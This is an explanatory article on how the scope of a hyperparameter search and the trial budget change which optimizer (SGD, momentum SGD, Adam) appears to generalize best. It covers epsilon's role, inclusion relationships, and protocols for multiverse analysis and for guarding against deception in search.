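# How the breadth of hyperparameter search changes which training method appears to generalize best

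## What is compared, and why tuning can decide the result

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training means setting those values from data. A training method is any procedure that takes data and an architecture (the layout of the network) and produces a trained model. Researchers often report that one training method generalizes better than another, meaning that its models make fewer errors on examples not used in training. But nearly every method has settings that the experimenter must choose, such as how large a step to take at each update, and a good method with badly chosen settings can lose to a worse one. Many published differences have shrunk, vanished or reversed when someone searched harder for good settings.

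The longest-running disputes of this kind are about optimizers, the rules that update a model's parameters during training. Fine-tuning techniques and objectives meant to make models more robust are also training methods, and comparing them raises the same problem.

### Gradient training and the update rules

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer moves the parameters against the gradient, then computes a new gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. A gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so each step normally uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples, which gives a noisy ("stochastic") estimate of the gradient.

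Write θₜ for the parameters after step t, and gₜ for the minibatch gradient at step t, computed at θₜ₋₁. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, has the simplest rule:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Experimenters usually lower it as training goes on, following a schedule.

Momentum SGD steps along an accumulated sum of past gradients, uₜ, which starts at zero:

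uₜ = γ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

The momentum coefficient γ, often 0.9, controls how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. If the gradient stayed constant, uₜ would grow towards gₜ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the steps would end up ten times as long as those of SGD at the same η, so a learning rate that suits one method may not suit the other.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages, both starting at zero, and performs every operation separately for each parameter:

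mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

mₜ is a moving average of the gradient, and vₜ is a moving average of its square. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of older values fades in each average. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects for that (β₁ᵗ means β₁ to the power t). α is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested defaults of α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

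The division by √v̂ₜ makes Adam an adaptive optimizer. A parameter whose gradient is steadily 0.01 and one whose gradient is steadily 10 both move by about α per step, whereas under SGD the second would move a thousand times as far as the first. RMSProp and AdaGrad, two older adaptive optimizers, also divide by a measure of past gradient sizes. SGD and momentum SGD do not, so they are non-adaptive. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) points out that how adaptive Adam is depends on ε. When ε is much larger than √v̂ₜ, the denominator is nearly the same for every parameter and Adam behaves like momentum SGD. Muon, a more recent optimizer, approximately orthonormalizes the momentum of each weight matrix before stepping (*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026). PyTorch's *Muon* documentation assigns biases and embeddings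 to a standard optimizer such as AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step.

### Hyperparameters and how people search for them

Settings such as η, γ, β₁, β₂ and ε are hyperparameters, which the experimenter sets rather than training learns. The learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero at each step, are also hyperparameters. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) define the actual learning algorithm as the one obtained after someone chooses the hyperparameters.

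To choose hyperparameters, an experimenter defines a search space, which specifies the hyperparameters to vary and a range and scale for each. The experimenter then runs trials, each a training run with one setting, and keeps the best. Learning rates usually get a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.0001 to 0.001 receives as many trials as the range from 0.01 to 0.1.

Grid search tries every combination of a few values per hyperparameter, so five values for each of four hyperparameters require 625 trials. Random search draws each setting independently from the same space. Bergstra and Bengio explain its advantage with an example of nine trials on two hyperparameters, only one of which affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests three distinct values of that hyperparameter, while nine random draws test nine. In their experiments with neural networks, random search found models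 as good as or better than those from grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. They also found that only a few hyperparameters mattered on most datasets, but which ones mattered varied between datasets, so it is risky to decide in advance which ones a comparison can ignore.

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting to try. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) describes a version in which a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function then uses these predictions to select a setting, for instance the one with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far.

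The choice of search algorithm can favor one training method over another. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that plain random search exaggerates the importance of hyperparameters, because it simulates a user who lets diverging runs continue to the end. Its protocol instead uses Hyperband, which stops weak trials early. This penalizes an optimizer less for having many bad settings if those settings fail quickly.

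### Which data the score comes from

Picking the best trial requires data that the trials did not train on, and measuring how good it is requires data used for neither training nor picking. Experimenters therefore usually split their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, rank the trials on the validation set (or development set), and compute the reported score on the test set. If they ranked trials on the test set, the winner's score would be partly luck, and the luck would increase with the number of trials.

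The training, validation and test sets usually come from the same distribution, and accuracy on the test set is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. Naganuma and colleagues used several datasets built to measure it. Terra Incognita contains images from cameras at different locations, so a model can be trained on some locations and tested on another. In PACS, the style of the images changes, for example from photographs to sketches. "Generalizes better" can refer to either kind of accuracy, and a method may be best on one but not the other. A shift in the data also makes it less obvious which trial should represent a method, because the validation set no longer resembles the test set.

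### Method plus tuning procedure

An update rule such as Adam can't run until its hyperparameters have values, and some procedure has to choose them, even if it only copies the defaults. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, call most training algorithms templates and argue that the tuning protocol, including the search space, has to count as part of the algorithm. A study therefore always tests a method together with a tuning procedure, and either may be the reason a method wins.

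Fixing the hyperparameters in advance does not remove the problem. Dahl and colleagues sampled 100 settings for each of four optimizers and ran them on eight workloads (combinations of model, dataset and evaluation measure). Every setting of every optimizer did at least 16.9% worse on some workload than the best setting for that workload. For momentum SGD, the most affected of the four, the figure was 23.9%. A comparison at fixed settings therefore largely measures how well each method's settings happen to fit the workload.

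A search can be broad in how much of the space it covers, meaning which hyperparameters vary and over what ranges, or in how many trials the experimenter runs. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, lists both as goals that compete for the same limited budget. It uses the term "nuisance hyperparameters" for those that an experimenter must tune separately for each method to make the comparison fair. Holding any hyperparameter constant instead adds a caveat to the conclusion.

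More trials cannot find good settings that the search space excludes, and a search with few trials may miss good settings in a large space. If good settings fill a fraction p of the space, T independent random trials hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, which is about 64% for p = 5% and T = 20. Making the space ten times larger without adding any good settings lowers that probability to below 10%.

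Dahl and colleagues showed the effect with a single optimizer, AdamW, and two search spaces, one inside the other. In the narrow space, the learning rate ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005 and the weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5, with β₁ fixed at 0.9. In the broad space, the learning rate ranged from 0.000005 to 0.02 and the weight decay from 0.000005 to 2, and β₁ also varied. They ran 100 trials in each space, then simulated a 20-trial search 1,000 times by drawing from those results. The narrow space gave the better median score on all eight workloads, though on some the margin was tiny. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset, the median validation error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. Another optimizer with an error of 23.8% would therefore have beaten AdamW tuned in the broad space but lost to AdamW tuned in the narrow one.

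This is unsurprising because, on a logarithmic scale, only about a tenth of the broad space has both learning rate and weight decay inside the narrow ranges, so a 20-trial search tries only about two points there. With enough trials, the broad space would do at least as well, since it contains the narrow one. The narrow space was good only because its designers chose ranges around good settings, which nobody can count on for a new method or an unfamiliar workload.

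### The dispute over adaptive optimizers

By 2017 Adam was the default optimizer in many deep learning frameworks. That year, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues reported in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that adaptive optimizers generalize worse than SGD, often significantly, even when they fit the training data equally well or better. Their claim was about in-distribution performance.

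Part of their case was a constructed example in which a linear classifier has more features than training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and the optimizer determines which one training reaches. When started from zero, SGD and momentum SGD reach the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Under a condition on the data, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam instead reach one whose nonzero weights all have the same magnitude.

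Wilson and colleagues then built data to exploit this. The first feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1; two more features always equal 1; every other feature is active in only one example. Only the first three features can contribute to the score of a new example, and giving them equal weight τ produces a score of τ(y + 2), which is positive whichever label is correct. The adaptive methods therefore classify every new example as positive, and their error can come arbitrarily close to one half, while SGD makes no errors. The example proves that the choice of optimizer alone can decide how a model generalizes, but not that this happens in ordinary networks, and the analysis left out ε.

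The experiments covered four tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, character-level language modelling on *War and Peace*, and discriminative and generative parsing (recovering the grammatical structure of sentences) on the Penn Treebank. The language and parsing models were built on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The experiments compared SGD and momentum SGD with AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, and each was repeated from five random starting points. Discriminative parsing was tested without RMSProp because the software did not offer it.

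The tuning covered only the initial learning rate and how it decayed. They judged a search over all the hyperparameters infeasible and had found these two to matter most. For each optimizer, they tried a logarithmic grid of about five learning rates and extended it when the best value lay at the edge. They then cut the learning rate either whenever the development score stopped improving or at fixed intervals. Everything else stayed at its default, including Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε, and momentum SGD used a constant 0.9. The defaults differed across workloads because the experiments used three software frameworks. RMSProp's averaging coefficient was 0.99 in Torch and 0.9 in TensorFlow.

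SGD did best on all four workloads, but by very different margins. On CIFAR-10 its test error was 7.65%, against 9.60% for RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. On *War and Peace* SGD had the lowest test loss, 1.212, with RMSProp close behind. In discriminative parsing the best development F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) were nearly equal, at 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam. In generative parsing Adam had the worst development score despite having one of the best training curves. The CIFAR-10 result needs some care because that dataset had no development set and Wilson and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest final training loss, an odd criterion for a test of generalization.

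They described the amount of tuning as equal for all methods, and it was equal in the sense that they tuned a learning rate and a decay scheme for each. But this search covered every hyperparameter in SGD's update rule and left out three of Adam's. Choi, Shallue and colleagues objected mainly to this restriction in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), and retested the claim with wider search spaces.

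## Choosing which hyperparameters to search, and over what ranges

Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with the hyperparameters the experimenter can tune. By this definition, Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with ε tuned are different optimizers, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. On this view, Wilson and colleagues compared a restricted Adam with an unrestricted SGD.

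The restriction matters because ε not only prevents division by zero but also determines which other optimizers Adam can approximate.

### When one optimizer includes another

Momentum SGD with γ = 0 is exactly SGD, so an experimenter who can set γ to any value can reproduce every SGD run with momentum SGD. Choi and colleagues call this an inclusion relationship. Their general definition also covers cases where one update rule can match another only in the limit. An update rule N includes an update rule M if, for every setting of M's hyperparameters, some sequence of settings for N makes N's update converge to M's at every step and for any history of parameters and gradients. The hyperparameters may change from step to step, as a learning rate does under a schedule.

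Adam includes momentum SGD in this sense. The derivation uses the update rules given earlier. Set β₁ = γ, so that the two methods forget old gradients at the same rate:

uₜ = γ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ (momentum SGD)

mₜ = γ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) gₜ (Adam)

Both start at zero, and every gradient enters Adam's average with an extra factor of 1 − γ, so mₜ = (1 − γ) uₜ at every step. After Adam's correction for starting at zero, this becomes

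m̂ₜ = (1 − γ) uₜ / (1 − γᵗ)

and Adam's step is therefore

α (1 − γ) uₜ / [(1 − γᵗ)(√v̂ₜ + ε)]

The aim is to make this equal to momentum SGD's step, η uₜ. Choosing α = η ε (1 − γᵗ) / (1 − γ) cancels everything except the part that differs between parameters:

Adam's step = η uₜ / (1 + √v̂ₜ/ε)

As ε grows, √v̂ₜ/ε shrinks towards zero for every parameter, and the step approaches η uₜ. β₂ stops mattering because it affects only v̂ₜ. The factor 1 − γᵗ makes α depend on the step number, but for γ = 0.9 the factor passes 0.99 at step 44, so a constant α is sufficient after the first few dozen steps.

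To see how gradual the change is, suppose the target is momentum SGD with η = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, and two parameters have constant gradients of 0.01 and 10. Momentum SGD's steps settle at η/(1 − γ) = 0.01 times the gradient, or 0.0001 and 0.1. With a constant positive gradient g, Adam's m̂ₜ and √v̂ₜ both equal g, so its step is αg/(g + ε). The rule above gives α = 0.01ε.

| ε | α | Step at gradient 0.01 | Step at gradient 10 | Ratio of the steps |
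|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.0091 | 92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.091 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 999 |
| Momentum SGD | | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The α in the top row isn't practical for training. It is included to show the ratio, which doesn't depend on α. How large ε must be to make Adam very close to momentum SGD depends on the size of the gradients. If every gradient in the network were around 0.0001, ε = 0.01 would be enough.

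The second column matters as much as the first. With ε at 10,000 and α left at its default of 0.001, the larger of the two steps would be about 0.000001, and training would barely progress. Someone who raised ε without raising α would conclude that large values of ε are useless.

Choi and colleagues place other optimizers in the same scheme. RMSProp with a momentum term also includes momentum SGD. NAdam, a variant of Adam, includes Nesterov momentum, a form of momentum SGD that applies the momentum term one step ahead.

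### Perfect tuning and real tuning

If optimizer N includes optimizer M, meaning that for any setting of M some setting of N behaves almost identically, then N's best result is at least as good as M's. With unlimited tuning, Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum SGD, and momentum SGD should never do worse than SGD. This applies only to the measure that the tuning optimizes, so picking trials by in-distribution accuracy guarantees nothing about accuracy on other data.

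In practice, tuning can break the argument in two ways. If an experimenter fixes ε at 10⁻⁸, the search excludes the settings at which Adam behaves like momentum SGD, and the inclusion no longer holds. Tuning ε preserves the inclusion but enlarges the search space, so the experimenter may not find good settings in the available trials. For example, the broader of Dahl and colleagues' two AdamW search spaces gave worse results at 20 trials.

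Choi and colleagues tested whether inclusion predicts the outcome of real comparisons. Their image-classification workloads ranged from a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their language workloads were an LSTM on *War and Peace* and a Transformer on LM1B, a corpus of about a billion words. They tuned each optimizer with budgets of 10 to 100 trials. A more general optimizer never did worse than one it includes. In particular, the adaptive optimizers never did worse than SGD or momentum SGD.

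On most workloads the tuned optimizers finished close together. The exception was the Transformer on LM1B, where the adaptive optimizers remained clearly ahead. This result is better evidence about adaptivity than the ties are. At large ε, Adam could at best have matched momentum SGD, so if the search tuned momentum SGD properly, Adam's lead must have come from settings at which it still rescales each parameter's step.

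In experiments by Choi and colleagues, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they reached 77.1% accuracy using NAdam with ε = 9475, nearly a trillion times the usual default. Once ε is much larger than √v̂ₜ, the step depends on α and ε only through their ratio, α/ε, so 9475 and 94,750 give practically the same training run if α changes in proportion. Some of the ten orders of magnitude must reflect this flat region, but a search that stopped at ε = 10⁻⁴ would have missed it entirely.

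Choi and colleagues found that fewer than 20 trials often sufficed once the search space was well chosen. They ran a first round of search to find good ranges and a second round inside them. The figure of fewer than 20 counts only the second round's trials, so it applies to people who already know roughly where to search.

### Two published rankings under a wider search

Choi and colleagues then took two rankings that seemed to contradict the inclusion relationships and tried to reproduce them.

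Wilson and colleagues found that SGD's test error on CIFAR-10 was about two percentage points below that of the best adaptive optimizer. Choi and colleagues trained the same kind of network (VGG, a deep convolutional design) and found the same ranking when they tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned other optimizer hyperparameters, including Adam's ε, the differences in test error disappeared. A broader search, which included the learning-rate schedule, improved every optimizer's results and still found no difference between them.

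Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated the exercise with their own code. They first searched a grid of learning rates spaced by powers of two, with Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, and found that the non-adaptive optimizers performed better. When they added ε to Adam's grid, all the optimizers performed about equally. The confidence intervals supported the wrong conclusion in the first experiment as strongly as they supported the opposite conclusion in the second. A significance test accounts for randomness between runs, but the error came from the first grid, which left out the settings that changed the result.

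*DeepOBS* (Schneider, Balles and Hennig, 2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, provided the second ranking. It compared SGD, momentum SGD and Adam on eight problems and tuned only the learning rate, trying 36 values between 10⁻⁵ and 100 on a logarithmic grid. The momentum coefficient γ stayed at 0.99, and Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε stayed at their defaults. The best learning rate was chosen by test accuracy, which makes all the scores slightly too good, and then run with ten random seeds. Adam compared well on most problems, but on CIFAR-100 momentum SGD reached 60.33% accuracy, against 57.06% for SGD and 56.15% for Adam. On character-level prediction of *War and Peace*, SGD led with 62.07%, against 61.30% for momentum SGD and 61.23% for Adam.

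The *War and Peace* ranking looks odd because momentum SGD with γ = 0 is SGD, so it could have matched SGD's score. But momentum SGD was run with γ fixed at 0.99. Choi and colleagues reproduced the rankings on both workloads by tuning only the learning rate, then added more hyperparameters to the search in stages. The rankings changed until they agreed with the inclusion relationships, with momentum SGD no longer doing worse than SGD and Adam no longer doing worse than momentum SGD.

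These retests refute the claim that Adam generalizes worse on those workloads whatever its hyperparameters, but they don't show that adaptive rescaling is harmless there. Choi and colleagues' final range for Adam's ε in the VGG retest was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. Cooper and colleagues kept moving their range upward until Adam's performance began to fall, and ended with 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for a later version of their experiment. At such values, √v̂ₜ is negligible next to ε for any gradient a working network is likely to produce, so Adam is effectively momentum SGD. The gap closed because the search found settings that switch the adaptivity off, which is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' suspicion that adaptivity was hurting generalization. Settling that question would require tuning everything else just as thoroughly while keeping ε small.

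### Which hyperparameters to free

Google's guide classifies hyperparameters as scientific, nuisance or fixed. A scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure, such as the choice of optimizer in an optimizer comparison. Nuisance hyperparameters are varied as well. Fixed ones are held constant, so the conclusion may hold only for their chosen values. A hyperparameter's category depends on the experiment, so weight decay is a nuisance hyperparameter when someone compares optimizers but a scientific one when someone tests whether weight decay helps.

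Experimenters have to fix some hyperparameters because their computing budget is limited, and each additional nuisance hyperparameter raises the risk of tuning all of them badly. Google advises fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than the extra tuning would be, and being most reluctant to fix one that interacts strongly with the scientific hyperparameter. By this standard, Adam's ε is a poor choice to fix. Its effect depends entirely on the optimizer, since SGD has no ε, and its value determines whether Adam behaves as an adaptive optimizer at all.

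Google's *Learning rate*, a companion page, recommends choosing which Adam hyperparameters to tune based on the number of trials. With fewer than 10 trials, it recommends tuning only the learning rate; with 10 to 25, β₁ as well; with 25 or more, also ε; and with substantially more than 25, also β₂. These are rules of thumb for practitioners who want a good model. Someone testing a claim about adaptive optimizers has more reason to include ε early, even if that requires more trials.

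### Why identical ranges are not equal treatment

Giving every optimizer the same numerical range can be unfair, because hyperparameters with the same name can do different things in different update rules. According to Google's guide, learning rates that work well for Adam and for Nesterov momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude. Wilson and colleagues used separate grids for this reason. On CIFAR-10, their best learning rate was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam. A shared range of 0.01 to 2 would have included every value they tried for SGD but none they tried for Adam, the largest of which was 0.005.

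Searching the same range for every optimizer can still work if the range is wide enough. Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, using a grid that covered seven orders of magnitude, and the best values on CIFAR-100 (0.158 for SGD, 0.00398 for momentum SGD, 0.001 for Adam) all lay well inside it. However, many of the 36 trials went to values that were hopeless for one optimizer or another.

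The sampling scale matters as well as the range. If ε were drawn uniformly between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, nine draws in ten would exceed 0.1, and values near the default would almost never come up. Sampling on a logarithmic scale avoids this. For γ and β₁, it is more useful to sample 1 − γ and 1 − β₁ logarithmically, because momentum SGD's steps settle at η/(1 − γ) times the gradient. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the steps ten times as long, as does raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, but only about one in a hundred uniform draws between 0 and 1 would exceed 0.99.

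The same formula shows that the best value of η depends on γ, and vice versa. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, SGD's best learning rate was 40 times that of momentum SGD. Dividing each rate by 1 − γ, which is 1 for SGD and 0.01 for momentum SGD at γ = 0.99, gives 0.158 and 0.398, which differ by a factor of only 2.5. The divided rates also differ by a factor of about 2.5 on *War and Peace*. An experimenter who searches over η/(1 − γ) instead of η can therefore use a much narrower range, whatever the value of γ.

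When ε is large, Adam's step depends on α/ε, so α and ε are coupled. Suppose training works only when α/ε lies within a particular factor-of-ten window. If ε varies over a wide range, α must too. Drawing α independently over ten orders of magnitude puts roughly one trial in ten inside the window, whereas drawing α/ε over three orders of magnitude that include the window puts about one in three there. Choi and colleagues used logarithmic scales and rewrote coupled hyperparameters in this way, which helps explain how they could search such wide ranges of ε with a few dozen trials.

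### Which values of ε still count as Adam

Unlike Choi and colleagues, Naganuma and colleagues limited ε in their main experiments on optimizers and out-of-distribution accuracy to values small enough that Adam still behaves as Adam. They tested larger values in a separate experiment, where Adam's out-of-distribution results moved away from those at the default ε and towards those of momentum SGD as ε rose.

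*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) provides further evidence that ε affects generalization and not only stability. In an experiment with RMSProp at several values of ε, generalization error increased as ε decreased, and the normalized margin (roughly, how far the training examples lie from the model's decision boundary, adjusted for the size of the parameters) shrank. Training did not converge with ε set to zero.

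If ε matters this much, the range searched for it determines what the comparison tests. A search with ε free tests whether well-tuned Adam is less accurate than momentum SGD. This is useful to know when choosing an optimizer, and Choi and colleagues found no loss of in-distribution accuracy with Adam. A search with ε kept small tests whether rescaling each parameter's step by its past gradients changes how the trained model generalizes. Studying that mechanism requires keeping ε small, because when ε is free, a tie may mean only that the search chose an ε large enough to make Adam behave like momentum SGD.

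The sentence "adaptive optimizers generalize worse" can express either claim, and much of the disagreement between Wilson and colleagues and Choi and colleagues comes from reading it differently. The restricted design has its own weakness, which is that no fixed number separates small ε from large. The boundary depends on √v̂ₜ, which varies between networks, between parameters and during training. Experimenters could record √v̂ₜ during training and report how ε compares with it, so that readers can tell whether the winning trial's ε was small or large.

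### Mapping the conclusion over the whole space

A wider search still keeps only the best trial for each optimizer and discards the rest. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, point out that such a retest is a proof by existence. One setting at which Adam matches momentum SGD is enough to refute a general claim that Adam does worse, but it shows little about how the two compare at other settings. They propose studying how the conclusion changes with the experimenter's choices.

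The method comes from psychology, where Steegen and colleagues reran a contested study under every combination of reasonable analysis choices and called the set of results a multiverse. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) had already suggested applying the idea to hyperparameters. It argues that even a researcher who publishes the whole plan in advance learns the result of only one possible series of decisions, and can't tell whether another would have led to a different conclusion.

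With continuous hyperparameters, nobody can run every combination, so Bell and colleagues fit a statistical model to a sample. The experimenter defines a search space and an evaluation function, such as the difference in test accuracy between two optimizers. A first batch of trials covers the space evenly. A Gaussian process then predicts the evaluation function everywhere, as in Bayesian optimization. Bell and colleagues next run the trials that would most reduce the total uncertainty of the predictions. Bayesian optimization would instead try the points that look best, but they want accurate predictions across the whole space.

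One experiment compared a search for the best score with an exploratory search on a small classifier with two hyperparameters. Both searches started from the same initial sample and ran 23 more trials each. The search for the best score suggested one small region of good settings, while the exploratory search revealed a long plateau along which one hyperparameter could take any value if the other changed with it. Both searches reached a similar best accuracy.

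In their first case study, Bell and colleagues revisit the dispute over adaptive optimizers, using VGG on CIFAR-10. They evaluated 96 points, with learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. Momentum SGD outperformed Adam over a wide band of learning rates starting at about 0.001. Adam did better below that band and, with more uncertainty, at the highest learning rates. A sensitivity analysis attributed about 99% of the variation to the learning rate and practically none to ε. They conclude that the learning rate determines which optimizer performs best, and that ε is unlikely to be the most efficient addition to a limited search.

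Both conclusions conflict with Choi and colleagues less than they appear to. Bell and colleagues' map covers ε only up to 10⁻⁴, whereas Adam's best settings in the VGG retest came from a search over ε values of a million and above, with α increased to match.

The finding about the learning rate has a more serious problem, because each point on the map compares the two optimizers at the same learning rate, although their best values are far apart. At 0.0003, the best value Wilson and colleagues found for Adam on this dataset, momentum SGD makes little progress, and at 0.5, their best for momentum SGD, Adam's steps are much too large. The winner would change with the learning rate even if the two optimizers were equally good when tuned. A map with a separate learning rate for each optimizer would need one more dimension, but it could show whether momentum SGD's advantage remains when both are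 near their best.

The second case study suits the method better. Researchers had reported that models trained with large minibatches generalize worse. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, together with the learning rate, over three architectures and three datasets. They kept only models with at least 99% training accuracy, which excluded more than half of the 224 trials. Taken alone, batch size had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy (−0.2), and the learning rate had almost none (0.08). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the map showed a ridge along which test accuracy held steady as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent drop in test accuracy from large batches. On the third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, no model that passed the filter got above 1% test accuracy, so the finding rests on two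 closely related datasets.

Bell and colleagues anticipate the objection that choosing a search space is itself a choice. They reply that stating dimensions and bounds is more principled than picking single points, and that it exposes the assumptions for others to challenge and extend. The reply is fair. Because they state their upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on ε, for example, a reader can see that the map leaves out larger values. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (2024), which extends multiverse analysis from accuracy to the representations inside models, recommends covering "all reasonable combinations of reasonable choices", but someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable.

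### Guarding a conclusion against the choice of space

Cooper and colleagues consider a worst case in which a demon, borrowed from Descartes, wants to mislead a researcher about two training methods. The demon can run as many honest, reproducible searches as a time budget t allows, choosing the ranges, grids and random seeds. It can then delete any results it dislikes before handing over the rest. Real researchers are rarely so malicious, but a procedure that withstands the demon also protects against bad luck and wishful thinking.

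They express the requirement in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Let p be a claim such as "SGD outperforms Adam". B p means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ p means that the demon has a strategy that reliably makes p true within expected time t. A procedure is safe against deception if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p)

A researcher must not be able to reach both a conclusion and its negation within the same budget by changing the search settings. Grid search on the VGG workload fails this requirement because one grid supports the conclusion that non-adaptive optimizers outperform adaptive ones, while another supports the conclusion that they do not.

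Any naive method of drawing conclusions can be made safe by adding one condition. A skeptical researcher concludes p only if the naive method concludes p and the demon could not have led the naive method to ¬p within time t. If the demon could still lead this researcher to either conclusion, there would be a contradiction, because concluding p requires that no strategy can lead the naive method to ¬p within that time, while concluding ¬p requires that one can. However, checking the condition directly would require knowing the outcome of every search the demon might run.

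Cooper and colleagues therefore give a version that a researcher can carry out. The researcher runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, draws a conclusion from each group separately, and accepts it only if all R groups agree. They prove that this is safe if R is at least √(t·e^(DK)/K), where t is the demon's budget and D limits how much the demon can change the sampling distribution, so that no setting is more than e^D times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. For fixed D and K, the number of trials the researcher needs grows only with the square root of t.

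The constant can be large. If time is measured in training runs, K = 10, and the demon has 10,000 runs, the researcher needs about 52 groups, or 520 trials, for D = 0.1. For D = 1 the researcher needs about 4,700 groups, or 47,000 trials, which is several times the demon's total. D is also finite only if all the permitted distributions cover the same settings, so the guarantee applies only after everyone has agreed on the outer limits of the space. It does not protect against a switch from ε = 10⁻⁸ to a range that includes 10¹⁰, the change that reversed the VGG result.

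When Cooper and colleagues applied the defense to VGG on CIFAR-10, they searched ε over the range from their preliminary search, 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They ran 200 trials each for SGD, momentum SGD and Adam, and relaxed the rule to save computation. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew 11 results at random and took the majority verdict, and they accepted a conclusion only if a set share of the rounds gave the same verdict. The claim that SGD beats Adam failed in 78.8% of the rounds, and the same claim for momentum SGD failed in 83.2%. At a threshold of 75% the procedure rejects both claims, and at 80% it rejects only the one about momentum SGD. At 90% it reaches no conclusion about either, which is sensible because the optimizers perform almost identically.

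The threshold must also be chosen, and Cooper and colleagues say that no single level of skepticism suits every task. They advise researchers to state how they chose their ranges, grids and sampling distributions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's later thesis, repeats this advice and adds that what counts as a reasonable choice ultimately depends on what the research community accepts.

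## Setting the search budget and reporting results at each budget

Even when the search spaces are fixed, the ranking of two methods can change as the number of trials grows. A score reported at one budget describes only that budget, but an experimenter who tuned by random search can estimate the scores at smaller budgets without training more models.

### The expected best of n trials

Trials in a random search are independent of one another. Write F(y) for the probability that a single trial gets a validation score of y or lower. The best of n trials is y or lower only if all n trials are, so

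P(best of n ≤ y) = F(y)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is the amount by which this function jumps at v. Summing over the possible scores gives the expected best:

E[best of n] = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

Here F(v⁻) is the probability that a single trial scores strictly below v.

Suppose that in each trial, method A scores 90 or 80 with equal chance, while method B scores 92 with probability 0.1 and 80 otherwise. After n independent trials, A's best score is 80 only if every trial scored 80, which has probability 0.5ⁿ, so its expected best score is 90 − 10(0.5ⁿ). By the same reasoning, B's is 92 − 12(0.9ⁿ).

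| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.000 | 81.200 |
| 5 | 89.688 | 84.914 |
| 10 | 89.990 | 87.816 |
| 17 | 90.000 | 89.999 |
| 18 | 90.000 | 90.199 |
| 50 | 90.000 | 91.938 |

A performs better with up to 17 trials, and B performs better with 18 or more. On average, a team that can run 10 trials will correctly prefer A, and a team that can run 50 will correctly prefer B.

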